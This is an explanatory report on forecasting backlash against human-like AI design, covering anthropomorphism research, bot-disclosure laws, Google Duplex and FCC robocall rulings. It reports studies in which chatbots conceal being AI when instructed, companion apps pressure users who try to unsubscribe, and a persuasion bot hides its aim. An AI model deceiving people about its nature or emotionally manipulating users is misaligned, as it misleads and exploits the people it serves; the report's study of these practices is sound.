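# Forecasting regulatory and market backlash against human-like AI design

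## Human-like design and what counts as a backlash

Anthropomorphic design means giving an AI system features that make it seem like a person, such as a human voice, a name, claims of feeling, or memory of past conversations. Companies use these features in phone agents, customer-service bots, general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and apps that sell friendship or romance. Some of these products have led to bans, fines, lawsuits or lost customers, while others have sold for years without much trouble. People who build, buy, insure or regulate these systems want to predict which products will face a backlash. To do that, they need a definition of "backlash" that they can check, which depends on what the features are and how they affect people.

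### The features

An AI system can seem human partly because of how it delivers its replies. Synthetic speech can include pauses, breaths and the occasional "um", and a text bot can wait a few seconds before replying, as though someone were typing. Synthetic speech can also be made to sound like a particular real person, which is called a voice clone. The system may have a first name, a face or animated avatar, and in some apps a job and a home city. It may call itself "I", describe a childhood or say it feels lonely. Some features appear only over time, such as memory of earlier conversations and messages sent without a prompt from the user.

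Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, sorted human-like wording into fourteen behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building such as empathy. They ran 960 simulated five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. First-person pronouns and validation of the user appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Most of the behaviours tended to appear only after the opening exchange, so a reviewer who judges a product by one question will miss much of what a regular user sees. Newer models will have different frequencies, but the classification does not depend on those frequencies. The behaviours also differ in risk, since saying "I" is fairly innocuous, whereas expressions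 of attachment may foster dependence.

Many of these features occur together in companion chatbots, which are built or used for a continuing personal relationship rather than a task. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) counts any system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. Interviews in *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat et al., 2026) support this broad definition, since about a third of the fifteen ChatGPT users interviewed had found emotional support in what they mostly treated as a productivity tool.

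Apps built for the purpose go much further. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues audited five of them in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) and logged 171 instances of anthropomorphic design. Over a third of these implied that the character had emotions, desires or other inner states. Replika has a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Linky sends many unsolicited messages and does not clearly mark which come from AI characters and which from human users.

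### Why people respond to a machine they know is a machine

The first chatbot drew this response. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and dropped the pieces into a stock frame. A template for "I am ..." turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and the procedure doesn't depend on what "unhappy" means. Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. The patient assumes the question has a purpose, so the user in effect supplies the understanding.

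According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users stayed attached to Weizenbaum's chatbot even after he told them how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Experimental evidence came in the 1990s, when Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford developed the "computers are social actors" theory. Their book *The Media Equation* (1996) summarised it as "media equals real life". Reeves and Nass argued that people react automatically to social cues, even from a computer, because for nearly all of human evolution only living beings showed rich social behaviour. In a 1994 experiment, a computer tutored students, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on that same computer gave it 5.6 on average, while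 those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to it.

The original experiment had ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off as people get used to it. If so, this matters for forecasting, because both the appeal of human-like products and the alarm about them might fade on their own.

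For chatbots this seems doubtful. The original design removed the computer's voice, face and use of the word "I", so a null result there is weak evidence about products that have all three. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes much the same argument, but as an expectation rather than a finding. Better evidence comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes. They were told it was a chatbot, and the model was instructed not to pass itself off as human. Almost 68% still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike. Frequent AI users did not differ significantly from infrequent users, which is evidence against a pure novelty effect, although a single survey cannot track how people's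 ratings change as they get used to chatbots.

When asked what had made the bot seem human or not, these participants mostly mentioned ordinary features of the conversation, such as its flow (32%), whether the bot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. A company could therefore remove every claim that its bot has feelings and the bot would still keep much of its human-like effect.

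Heavy chatbot users can become attached to an AI without believing that it is sentient. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika. About 28% of the Replika users thought that AI was already sentient, against 9% of the ChatGPT users. Yet in interviews, most Replika users described emotional bonds as strong as human ones or stronger. One, a 52-year-old man, called his Replika "like a person but better". Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for this deep attachment to something that the user does not regard as a real person. Such users already know that they are talking to a machine, so a notice to that effect would give them no new information.

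### What the features sell, and what they provoke

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute human-like design to competition for attention and market share, and the audited companion apps show how this works. Paradot notified a tester that the character was forming memories, then offered a paid upgrade when the tester tapped to see them. Replika places the character's avatar behind the subscription screen. Rauh and colleagues report that when testers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the apps produced expressions of sadness or pressed them to defend the decision.

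Whether human-like design helps a company depends on what the company wants from it. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the bot's name, tone, reply speed and warmth. The most human version scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness than the least human one. Engagement often rose with human-likeness. Trust rose only in some groups, and a design that built trust in one country could lower it in another. In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) showed 536 people in China a sleep-advice video with a presenter labelled as AI-generated. The more human-like version felt more socially present but had no direct effect on trust in the advice. The evidence therefore gives less support to a firm that adds a voice and a name in order to be believed than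 to one that wants longer sessions, though longer sessions are a large part of what critics object to.

The oldest complaint is that human-like design deceives people, who may mistake the machine for a human or its professed feelings for real ones. A bot-disclosure law, which requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine, addresses the first mistake but does little about the second. Another complaint is emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that the user finds hard to give up or that displaces other relationships. Impersonation differs from both because it can harm people who have never used the product, such as an actor or relative whose voice someone has cloned.

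In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) give two reasons against simply removing human-like features. Language models learn from human writing, so human-likeness arises even when nobody designs it, and developers may not fully control it. A chatbot with no human qualities would also provide little companionship. Teo and colleagues presume that benefits and harms both grow with the degree of human-likeness. If they are right, the practical dispute is over which human-like features chatbots should have and to what degree, and a forecast about "human-like AI" in general is too coarse to be useful.

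### Four outcomes that can come apart

People use "backlash" for at least four events: a public outcry, a voluntary change by the company, a binding restriction, and a loss of business. Regulatory backlash is the third kind, in which new laws, rules, fines or official lawsuits restrict a product because of its human-like features. Market backlash is the fourth, in which a company loses users, buyers, partners, insurers or investors because of those features. A public outcry may precede either of these or have no further effect. It may begin with a focusing event, a sudden, vivid incident that draws public and official attention to a problem.

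Each of the four needs a resolution criterion, the exact test that decides whether a forecast came true.

| Outcome | What settles it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Outcry | Within 30 days, three national news organisations publish their own reporting of objections to a human-like feature, and a legislator, regulator or established campaign group publicly calls for action | Angry posts, or a single critical article |
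| Voluntary change | The company removes, limits or labels the feature in a dated announcement or release, and no law or order in force requires it | A promise to review the feature |
| Binding restriction | A bill becomes law, an agency adopts a rule or issues an order or fine, or a public authority files a lawsuit, and the measure targets human-likeness | A bill, a hearing, non-binding guidance, or a private lawsuit |
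| Loss of custom | Active users or revenue fall by at least 10% over six months and survey or company evidence gives the feature as a main reason; or a named buyer, partner, insurer or investor withdraws and gives that reason | A fall with no established cause |

The numbers are conventions, and eight or fifteen per cent would work as well as ten, but a forecaster has to fix the figure before the event and not change it afterwards. The same goes for dates. A law counts from enactment, even if its duties start a year later. A government lawsuit counts from filing, but the forecaster records its result separately, because a complaint alone restrains nobody and a court may dismiss it.

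A reaction must also oppose human-like design to count as backlash. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so widely that the company temporarily restored it and began making its successor warmer. Those complaints do not count, because users were asking for human-likeness. Likewise, cancellations by subscribers who object to a company removing a character's affection are not evidence of market backlash.

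Suppose a firm sells Tansy, a bedtime app that speaks in a soft voice, remembers the user's worries, and sends a message at noon that reads "I've been thinking about you." A widower tells a newspaper that he has stopped seeing his friends. Three national papers follow up within the month, and a senator demands an inquiry. The firm voluntarily drops the noon message. No legislature or agency acts, and the publicity brings in new subscribers. There has been an outcry and a voluntary change, but no regulatory action or loss of customers, so whether Tansy faced a "backlash" depends on which of these four the speaker means by the word.

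The reverse could also happen. No newspaper notices Tansy, but a state enacts a law on companion chatbots because of another company's product, and Tansy must now interrupt its stories with a reminder that it is software. Later, a hospital chain ends its contract and tells the firm that patients found the voice unsettling. The firm now faces a binding restriction and has lost a customer, without any outcry over Tansy or voluntary change.

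### Laws with more than one target

Legislators seldom write laws about human-likeness alone. If a teenager confides in a chatbot character for months and then gets dangerous advice from it, a bill written in response is likely to address several aspects of the case, such as the attachment, the advice, the user's age and the stored intimate records. American laws on companion chatbots combine issues in this way. A law also has to describe which products it covers, and human-likeness is a convenient way to do so even when the duties that follow concern suicide prevention or age checks. Scholars have some of the same difficulty separating these issues. Knox and colleagues set aside general risks such as privacy and bias, but include them where they interact with companionship.

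One way to tell whether a duty targets human-like design is to consider whether it would make sense for a plain search box. A duty to withhold instructions for self-harm, check ages or protect stored records makes as much sense there as in a companion app, so its target is content, age or privacy. A duty to remind users that no human is present, a ban on simulated heartbreak when the user logs off, and a requirement of consent before copying someone's voice would all be pointless for a search box, because they target human-likeness.

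A law with at least one binding duty aimed at human-likeness counts as one case of regulatory backlash, however many such duties it contains, and is labeled "mixed" if it also has other targets. A law with no such duty does not count, even if its title mentions companion chatbots. Fines and lawsuits are classified by the authority's findings or allegations instead of by duties. A fine on a companion app purely for mishandling data is a privacy case, but if the authority also faults the app for feigning affection, the case is mixed. An age limit counts only if it restricts access to a human-like feature. A rule that bars minors from romantic role-play with a character therefore counts as mixed, while a rule that requires every app to verify ages does not count.

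This broad rule gives a sprawling child-safety act with one line on disclosure the same weight as an outright ban on simulated partners. Counting only the pure cases would be worse, because it would exclude laws that clearly change how human a product may seem. Since the mixed cases are labeled, a forecaster can still remove them and see how much the estimate changes.

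## Laws that make bots say they are bots

Disclosure is the mildest restriction a legislature can place on human-like design, because a company can keep the bot's voice, name and memory as long as it tells people they are dealing with a machine. Such a law still counts as regulatory backlash. Forecasters need to know whether it usually satisfies the people who called for it, which would suggest that a product's troubles are nearly over, or is usually an early warning of tougher rules.

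### California's SB 1001

California was the first American state to pass such a law. The governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018) on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. Its main provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The ban applies only if the user of the bot also intends to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot does not violate the section, provided that the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform.

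Many bots fall outside SB 1001. A bot that befriends a user and sells him nothing is lawful, even if he believes it is human. A sales bot is arguably lawful too if its owner never considered whether customers would mistake it for a person, because the owner had no intent to mislead them. Schwartz (2019) pointed out that the law would hardly affect public-service bots either.

The law's narrowness reflects what legislators feared in 2018. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, the main concern was that bots would deceptively influence commerce and politics. The statute accordingly treats a bot as an automated online "account", which describes a fake social network profile better than a talking assistant. The committee had also raised First Amendment concerns about the 2018 bill. Older chatbots recite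 lines that programmers wrote, so regulating the bots' speech comes close to regulating the programmers' speech. These concerns probably helped to keep the final text narrow.

SB 1001 also has no express enforcement mechanism. Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots* noted that the law gave private individuals no right to sue, so regulators and plaintiffs might have to rely on the state's general unfair-competition law. With so many elements to prove and no dedicated enforcer, forecasters could infer very little from an absence of cases, since companies could be complying or hardly any conduct could fit the intent test.

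AB 410 proposed to fix much of this. It would cover any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever the bot's purpose, and would require operators to make their bots answer truthfully when asked whether they are bots. The attorney general and local prosecutors would enforce it with civil penalties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that a duty covering harmless bots as well as deceptive ones serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. The committee thought both points debatable, partly because courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. The bill was still a proposal when MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* surveyed state chatbot laws in early 2026.

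### Utah, Maine and Colorado

Other states have dropped the intent test and differ mainly in what triggers the notice. In Utah, a business generally has to disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a customer asks. According to MultiState, Utah's original law required disclosure at the outset only in certain regulated occupations, and a 2025 amendment, SB 226, applied the on-request duty to any supplier that uses generative AI with a consumer in connection with a transaction. Maine's LD 1727 requires a clear and conspicuous notice, but only if a reasonable consumer would believe that the bot was human. Colorado's much broader AI act, SB 205, requires companies to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, but it had not yet taken effect in early 2026.

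A duty to disclose on request protects only people who ask, and most people don't ask directly. In *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) gave 784 people from 49 countries hypothetical conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% asked directly. Some asked whether the speaker was married or proposed a video call, and 37% made no explicit attempt to find out.

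The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, which played roles such as a bank's customer-service agent. Depending on the model, text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and speech models in 10% to 57%. A single instruction to hide this lowered even the best performers' disclosure rates below 30%. Newer models may do better, but whoever deploys the bot still writes its instructions. A Utah customer who suspects Clara is a bot but asks indirectly may therefore never find out, and the shop may not have broken any law.

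### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European rule is broader. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The rule applies whatever the provider's intentions, even if nothing is for sale. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If the mattress shop bought Clara ready-made and kept the maker's branding, the duty falls on the maker.

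The notice must be clear and distinguishable, and it must come no later than the first interaction. Neither a clause in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "agent" is enough, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026).

Providers are exempt from the duty if it is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* calls for a narrow reading of this exemption. A broad reading could exempt nearly every chatbot, since most users know what they are using. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, apply the test to an average member of the system's actual audience, so a product for children or older people will tend to need more disclosure. Survey evidence gives some support for this strictness. When Gausen and colleagues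 surveyed 503 British adults, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office has a limited role, mainly where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

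In 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act through its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments in force since 27 July. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), rules on stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, but the chatbot duty applied from 2 August 2026 as planned, along with the duties to disclose deepfakes and emotion recognition. The omnibus delayed only one Article 50 duty, which is to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives a later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection interoperable. A forecaster should still record the chatbot duty as a 2024 event, because the EU enacted it that year.

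### What disclosure costs a company

Whether companies resist these laws should depend on what disclosure costs them, and the best-known estimate of lost sales is large. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from a bot or a human worker. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* reports that the customers came from a financial-services company and that the timing of the disclosure varied. Undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. The loss was smaller when the bot disclosed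 later or the customer had earlier experience with AI.

Temple University's Fox School of Business publicised the study in *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), under a headline that made the improvement conditional on not revealing that the chatbot was a bot.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment from the same period that measured cooperation instead of sales. The dispute over Google Duplex, a phone assistant that could pass as human, prompted the study. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. About half played against a learning algorithm and the rest against a person. Within each group, the researchers told some players the truth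 about whether their partner was human and others the opposite, to separate the effect of how the partner played from the effect of what people believed it to be.

The algorithm drew slightly more cooperation than human partners did, 46% against 41%. But when it played openly as a bot, cooperation dropped by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage. The prejudice persisted through fifty rounds of play. It also persisted among another 190 players who were told that people do better if they treat the bot as a human.

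Few people in 2019 had talked to a competent machine, and later studies have mostly found milder effects. The closest to a replication of the sales study is *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), in which a voice bot called 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosure at the start cut the probability of a response by around 11%. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, because offering a driver work is easier than selling a loan. In an investment game with voice agents, Schanke, Burtch and Ray found no evidence that disclosure affects trust.

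In the truck experiment, Xu and colleagues also gave the bot interjections and filler words, which made drivers more likely to respond and to say they would accept an order. These features still improved outcomes when the bot disclosed that it was a bot. This is awkward for legislators, because a company that must label its bot has a reason to make it sound more human.

Labelled bots can evidently sell in web chat. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a vendor's trial of its own sales agent, which introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On 20 sites with staffed chat, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with the agent went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, against 11.20% for human staff. The trial had no undisclosed version, so it can't show how the label affected these results, and visitors who dislike bots may not have opened the chat. Revenue per visitor, a better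 measure for site owners because it includes those people, was 10.0% higher when the site offered the agent than when it offered none.

If these results hold up, resistance to disclosure should be strongest among firms that cold-call people, since they have the most to lose and web shops have much less. The cheapest way for these firms to comply is to disclose late or quietly. Article 50 rules this out by fixing when the notice must be given, while Utah's on-request rule largely allows it. Firms are therefore more likely to lobby over the timing and prominence of disclosure than over the principle.

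### People who already know

Disclosure laws tell people they are talking to an AI, which most chatbot users already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment, run in the week before Article 50 began to apply, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points, and people felt no less warmly towards the bot. Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the notice afterwards. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI.

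A third group saw the same label along with the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. People seem to respond to disclosure when it tells them something they didn't know. The equivalent for a companion app might be a notice that the character's messages are meant to keep the user subscribed, which no law discussed here requires.

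*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels in a setting closer to attachment than political persuasion is. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Stronger banners, warning that the bot might validate users even when they were wrong, lowered trust a little, but people felt just as understood and cared for and were no more willing to mend the quarrel.

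Some evidence points the other way. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that an AI label makes people feel less heard. The findings are compatible if people in that study would otherwise have thought a human wrote the words. Results from an eight-turn conversation also may not apply to relationships, though the attached Replika users Manoli and colleagues interviewed would have learned nothing new from a banner.

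### End point or first step

Regulation of bots that sell mattresses or take bookings will probably go no further than disclosure. Disclosure duties have also survived attempts to cut back AI rules. Two proposals to amend Colorado's act would have scrapped most of its provisions but kept the disclosure duty, and the EU left its chatbot notice in place while it postponed the costlier high-risk rules. Disclosure is cheap to comply with, so it attracts little organised opposition outside telephone sales, and it addresses people's main complaint about such bots, that they were fooled.

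People who use companion chatbots already know they are talking to a bot, so a notice does little harm to the maker's business and nothing about emotional dependence. Legislators have gone further. California and New York enacted companion laws in 2025 that combine reminders with duties on self-harm, and *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that Washington has since restricted manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors and allowed private lawsuits. Regulators working within a disclosure regime also seem to doubt that one notice is enough. The European Commission's draft guidelines suggested periodic reminders where users may form emotional attachments, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, although nothing in the experiments suggests that repeated reminders would achieve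 more than a single one.

The phrase "first step" describes when disclosure laws arrived better than it explains why stricter laws followed. California's companion chatbot law came seven years after SB 1001, and MultiState attributes the newer laws to high-profile lawsuits and media investigations, chiefly about minors. Nobody had to show that disclosure had failed. The date of a disclosure law is therefore a poor predictor of when stricter rules will arrive, and a company whose users grow attached to its product should not expect compliance with a disclosure law to protect it.

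## Phone agents that sound human

A person who answers the phone can only hear the caller, and a firm that makes sales calls has more to lose than most by admitting that the voice is synthetic. Two American episodes drew different responses, one from a company and one from a regulator. In 2018 Google demonstrated a booking agent that passed for a human, and after two days of criticism it promised to build in disclosure. In 2024 a political consultant sent voters a fake phone message from President Joe Biden, and within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission had ruled on AI voices.

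### Google Duplex

On 8 May 2018, at Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex, an experimental service that phoned businesses to make bookings for users. In the recordings, it called a hair salon and a restaurant. Its speech included "um" and "hmm", and the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to software. The audience of programmers cheered, according to Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018).

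The reaction outside the hall was much worse. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and prominent critic of technology companies, called the demonstration "horrifying" on Twitter. She objected to the missing disclosure and to the hesitations, which she thought Google had added to deceive the listener.

Google's own staff had not settled how Duplex should present itself. On Wednesday Scott Huffman, an executive on the Assistant team, suggested that Duplex could introduce itself as the Google assistant calling on behalf of a client. He did not want to give it an obviously robotic voice, because "people will probably hang up". The same day Ryan Germick, a Google designer, told developers that the company did not want to pretend to be a human.

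*Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) reports that on Thursday 10 May Google announced it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in". For *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, Montgomery asked whether people would be told that an AI was calling, that it might be recording them, or something else, and Google declined to comment. Asked whether the promise was a response to the backlash, a spokesperson referred back to the statement.

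Google gave up little by making the promise. Duplex was not yet on the market, and a restaurant that wants the booking has a reason to stay on the line with a machine, unlike someone hearing a loan pitch.

The reaction to Duplex may only partly meet the test for an outcry. Several national outlets covered the objections within days, but the best-known critics were academics and journalists, not legislators, regulators or campaign groups.

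Google kept its word. By late June 2018, its demonstration calls opened by saying that the caller was Google's automated booking service and was recording the call. Google made this change before releasing Duplex to some owners of its Pixel phones that November, which makes it a clear case of voluntary change. Duplex was also less automated than it had seemed. In May 2019, Google told the New York Times that human callers had started about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that a person had stepped in on about 15% of the calls the software began.

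In late 2022 Google shut down a related feature that filled in forms on websites, but it kept the phone calls. In July 2025 it let people using its search engine across the United States have an AI call local businesses about prices, and that November it added calls to shops about stock. Google discloses on these calls that they are automated, and businesses can opt out. Neither launch provoked anything like the reaction of May 2018. The disclosure may be the reason, though after seven years of talking machines people would probably have been less shocked anyway.

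### Whether Duplex produced California's bot law

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced California's SB 1001 in February 2018, three months before the Duplex demonstration. The governor signed it that September, after the demonstration, which may be why people sometimes credit Duplex with the law.

The law's content fits even less well than its dates with the claim that criticism of Duplex led to it. The law narrowly bans deceptive online bots, so it doesn't cover a phone call to book a haircut. The publicity may still have won the bill some votes, since the dates don't rule that out. But forecasters should record Duplex as a case in which criticism led to a voluntary change and no binding restriction, because crediting it with the law would overstate the power of public outcry.

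### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like Biden's urged them to skip the primary and "save" their vote for the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, was responsible for the calls.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, adopted a ruling on AI voices on 2 February and released it on 8 February. It did not need a new law because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already barred most calls to homes and cellphones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent. Congress had not defined "artificial", so the FCC only had to decide whether the word covered AI-generated voices.

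The FCC reasoned in its ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. A federal appeals court had described the term "artificial" in much the same way in 2023. The FCC also relied on its 2020 decision about "soundboard" calls, which held that having a worker pick the recorded clips to play does not make a call live. By the same logic, a company cannot escape the law by arguing that its software is as good as a live agent.

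The FCC ruled quickly because it had already opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023 and stated then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law. On 16 January, five days before the fake call, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this. No commenter opposed the conclusion. The call probably explains why the ruling came in February, but a similar ruling was likely that year anyway.

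Companies may use AI-generated voices in robocalls if the recipient has consented, and for telemarketing the consent must be in writing. The FCC (2024) therefore overstated its ruling when it announced that it had made these voices "illegal", as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The caller has to identify the business or person behind the call, but the ruling does not require it to disclose that the voice is synthetic, so someone who once ticked a consent box can lawfully get a call from a human-sounding machine without ever finding out.

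The ruling counts as a binding restriction, though its target is mixed. The FCC issued it specifically to bring human-sounding voices under the consent rule, but that rule applies equally to recordings nobody would mistake for a person.

### What the callers paid

The penalties concerned caller ID more than the synthetic voice. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, chiefly because the calls displayed someone else's phone number. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that transmitted them, agreed to pay $1 million and to follow caller-ID authentication rules more strictly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

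In a roughly comparable earlier case, two conservative activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls in 2020 to voters in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. The calls used an ordinary recording, and the FCC fined the two men about $5.1 million. A robocall meant to keep people from voting evidently attracts a fine of several million dollars whether or not it uses AI.

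Such fines also often go uncollected. The FCC must refer unpaid penalties to the Justice Department, which actively pursued two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. Forecasters assessing whether a fine will deter anyone should therefore ask separately whether it will be paid.

### The disclosure rule that stalled

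In August 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed a rule to close the gap left by its earlier ruling. Callers would have to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of each call and, when asking for consent, tell people that it might cover AI calls. The proposal exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls.

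This time, industry commenters objected that no new rules were needed, while consumer groups wanted rules aimed at the calls most likely to confuse people, as Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024) reported. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, voted for the proposal but warned about "overdoing it early on". Donald Trump won the presidency that November and chose Carr to chair the agency.

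The FCC has apparently never adopted the rule. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed a pending bill that would require disclosure in robocalls where AI imitates a human. Congress would have little need for such a bill if the FCC already required this disclosure.

By then the FCC was instead moving to loosen its robocall rules. In October 2025 its three commissioners unanimously proposed to simplify or eliminate several of them, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. But the FCC dropped a plan, which consumer groups had fought, to repeal callers' duty to stop calling people who ask them to, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed rule change would have ended the right to tell robocallers*.

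### The Club for Growth petition

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group that was spending millions on the midterm elections, asked the FCC to let callers use an artificial voice, "including an AI-generated voice", in noncommercial political calls to cellphones without prior consent.

Since 1992 the FCC has allowed noncommercial callers to use artificial voices on residential landlines without consent. Club for Growth proposed allowing such calls to cellphones under the same conditions, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). A caller could ring a given number up to three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated way to opt out and keep a do-not-call list. The group's president, David McIntosh, argued that political speech deserves the same treatment the FCC already gives to calls about package deliveries and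 doctors' appointments.

Critics thought the conditions would do little. The limit applies to each caller separately, and an American election has many campaigns, committees and non-profits. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) added that callers would have ten days to honour a request to stop, a long time just before an election. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that an unwanted call disrupts someone's day at least as much when it is political. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that the change could weaken a major deterrent (*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, ABC News, 2026).

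Much of this would also apply to a crude recording, but the complaint about impersonation was specific to human-like voices, and the New Hampshire call gave opponents an example. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that campaigns could imitate a rival's voice. Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026) reports that Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "chaos so close to Election Day".

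The FCC's consumer bureau had invited comments on 4 September, with replies due by 19 October, and the Associated Press reported that a decision could come as soon as late October. But EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson told Al Jazeera the agency had no plans to move towards an order and that asking for comments was routine. EPIC was still urging the agency to reject the petition on 30 October, four days before the election. The FCC appears to have let the election pass without an order. No decision has surfaced since, including any formal refusal, so the petition could return before the next campaign.

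### Today's commercial calling agents

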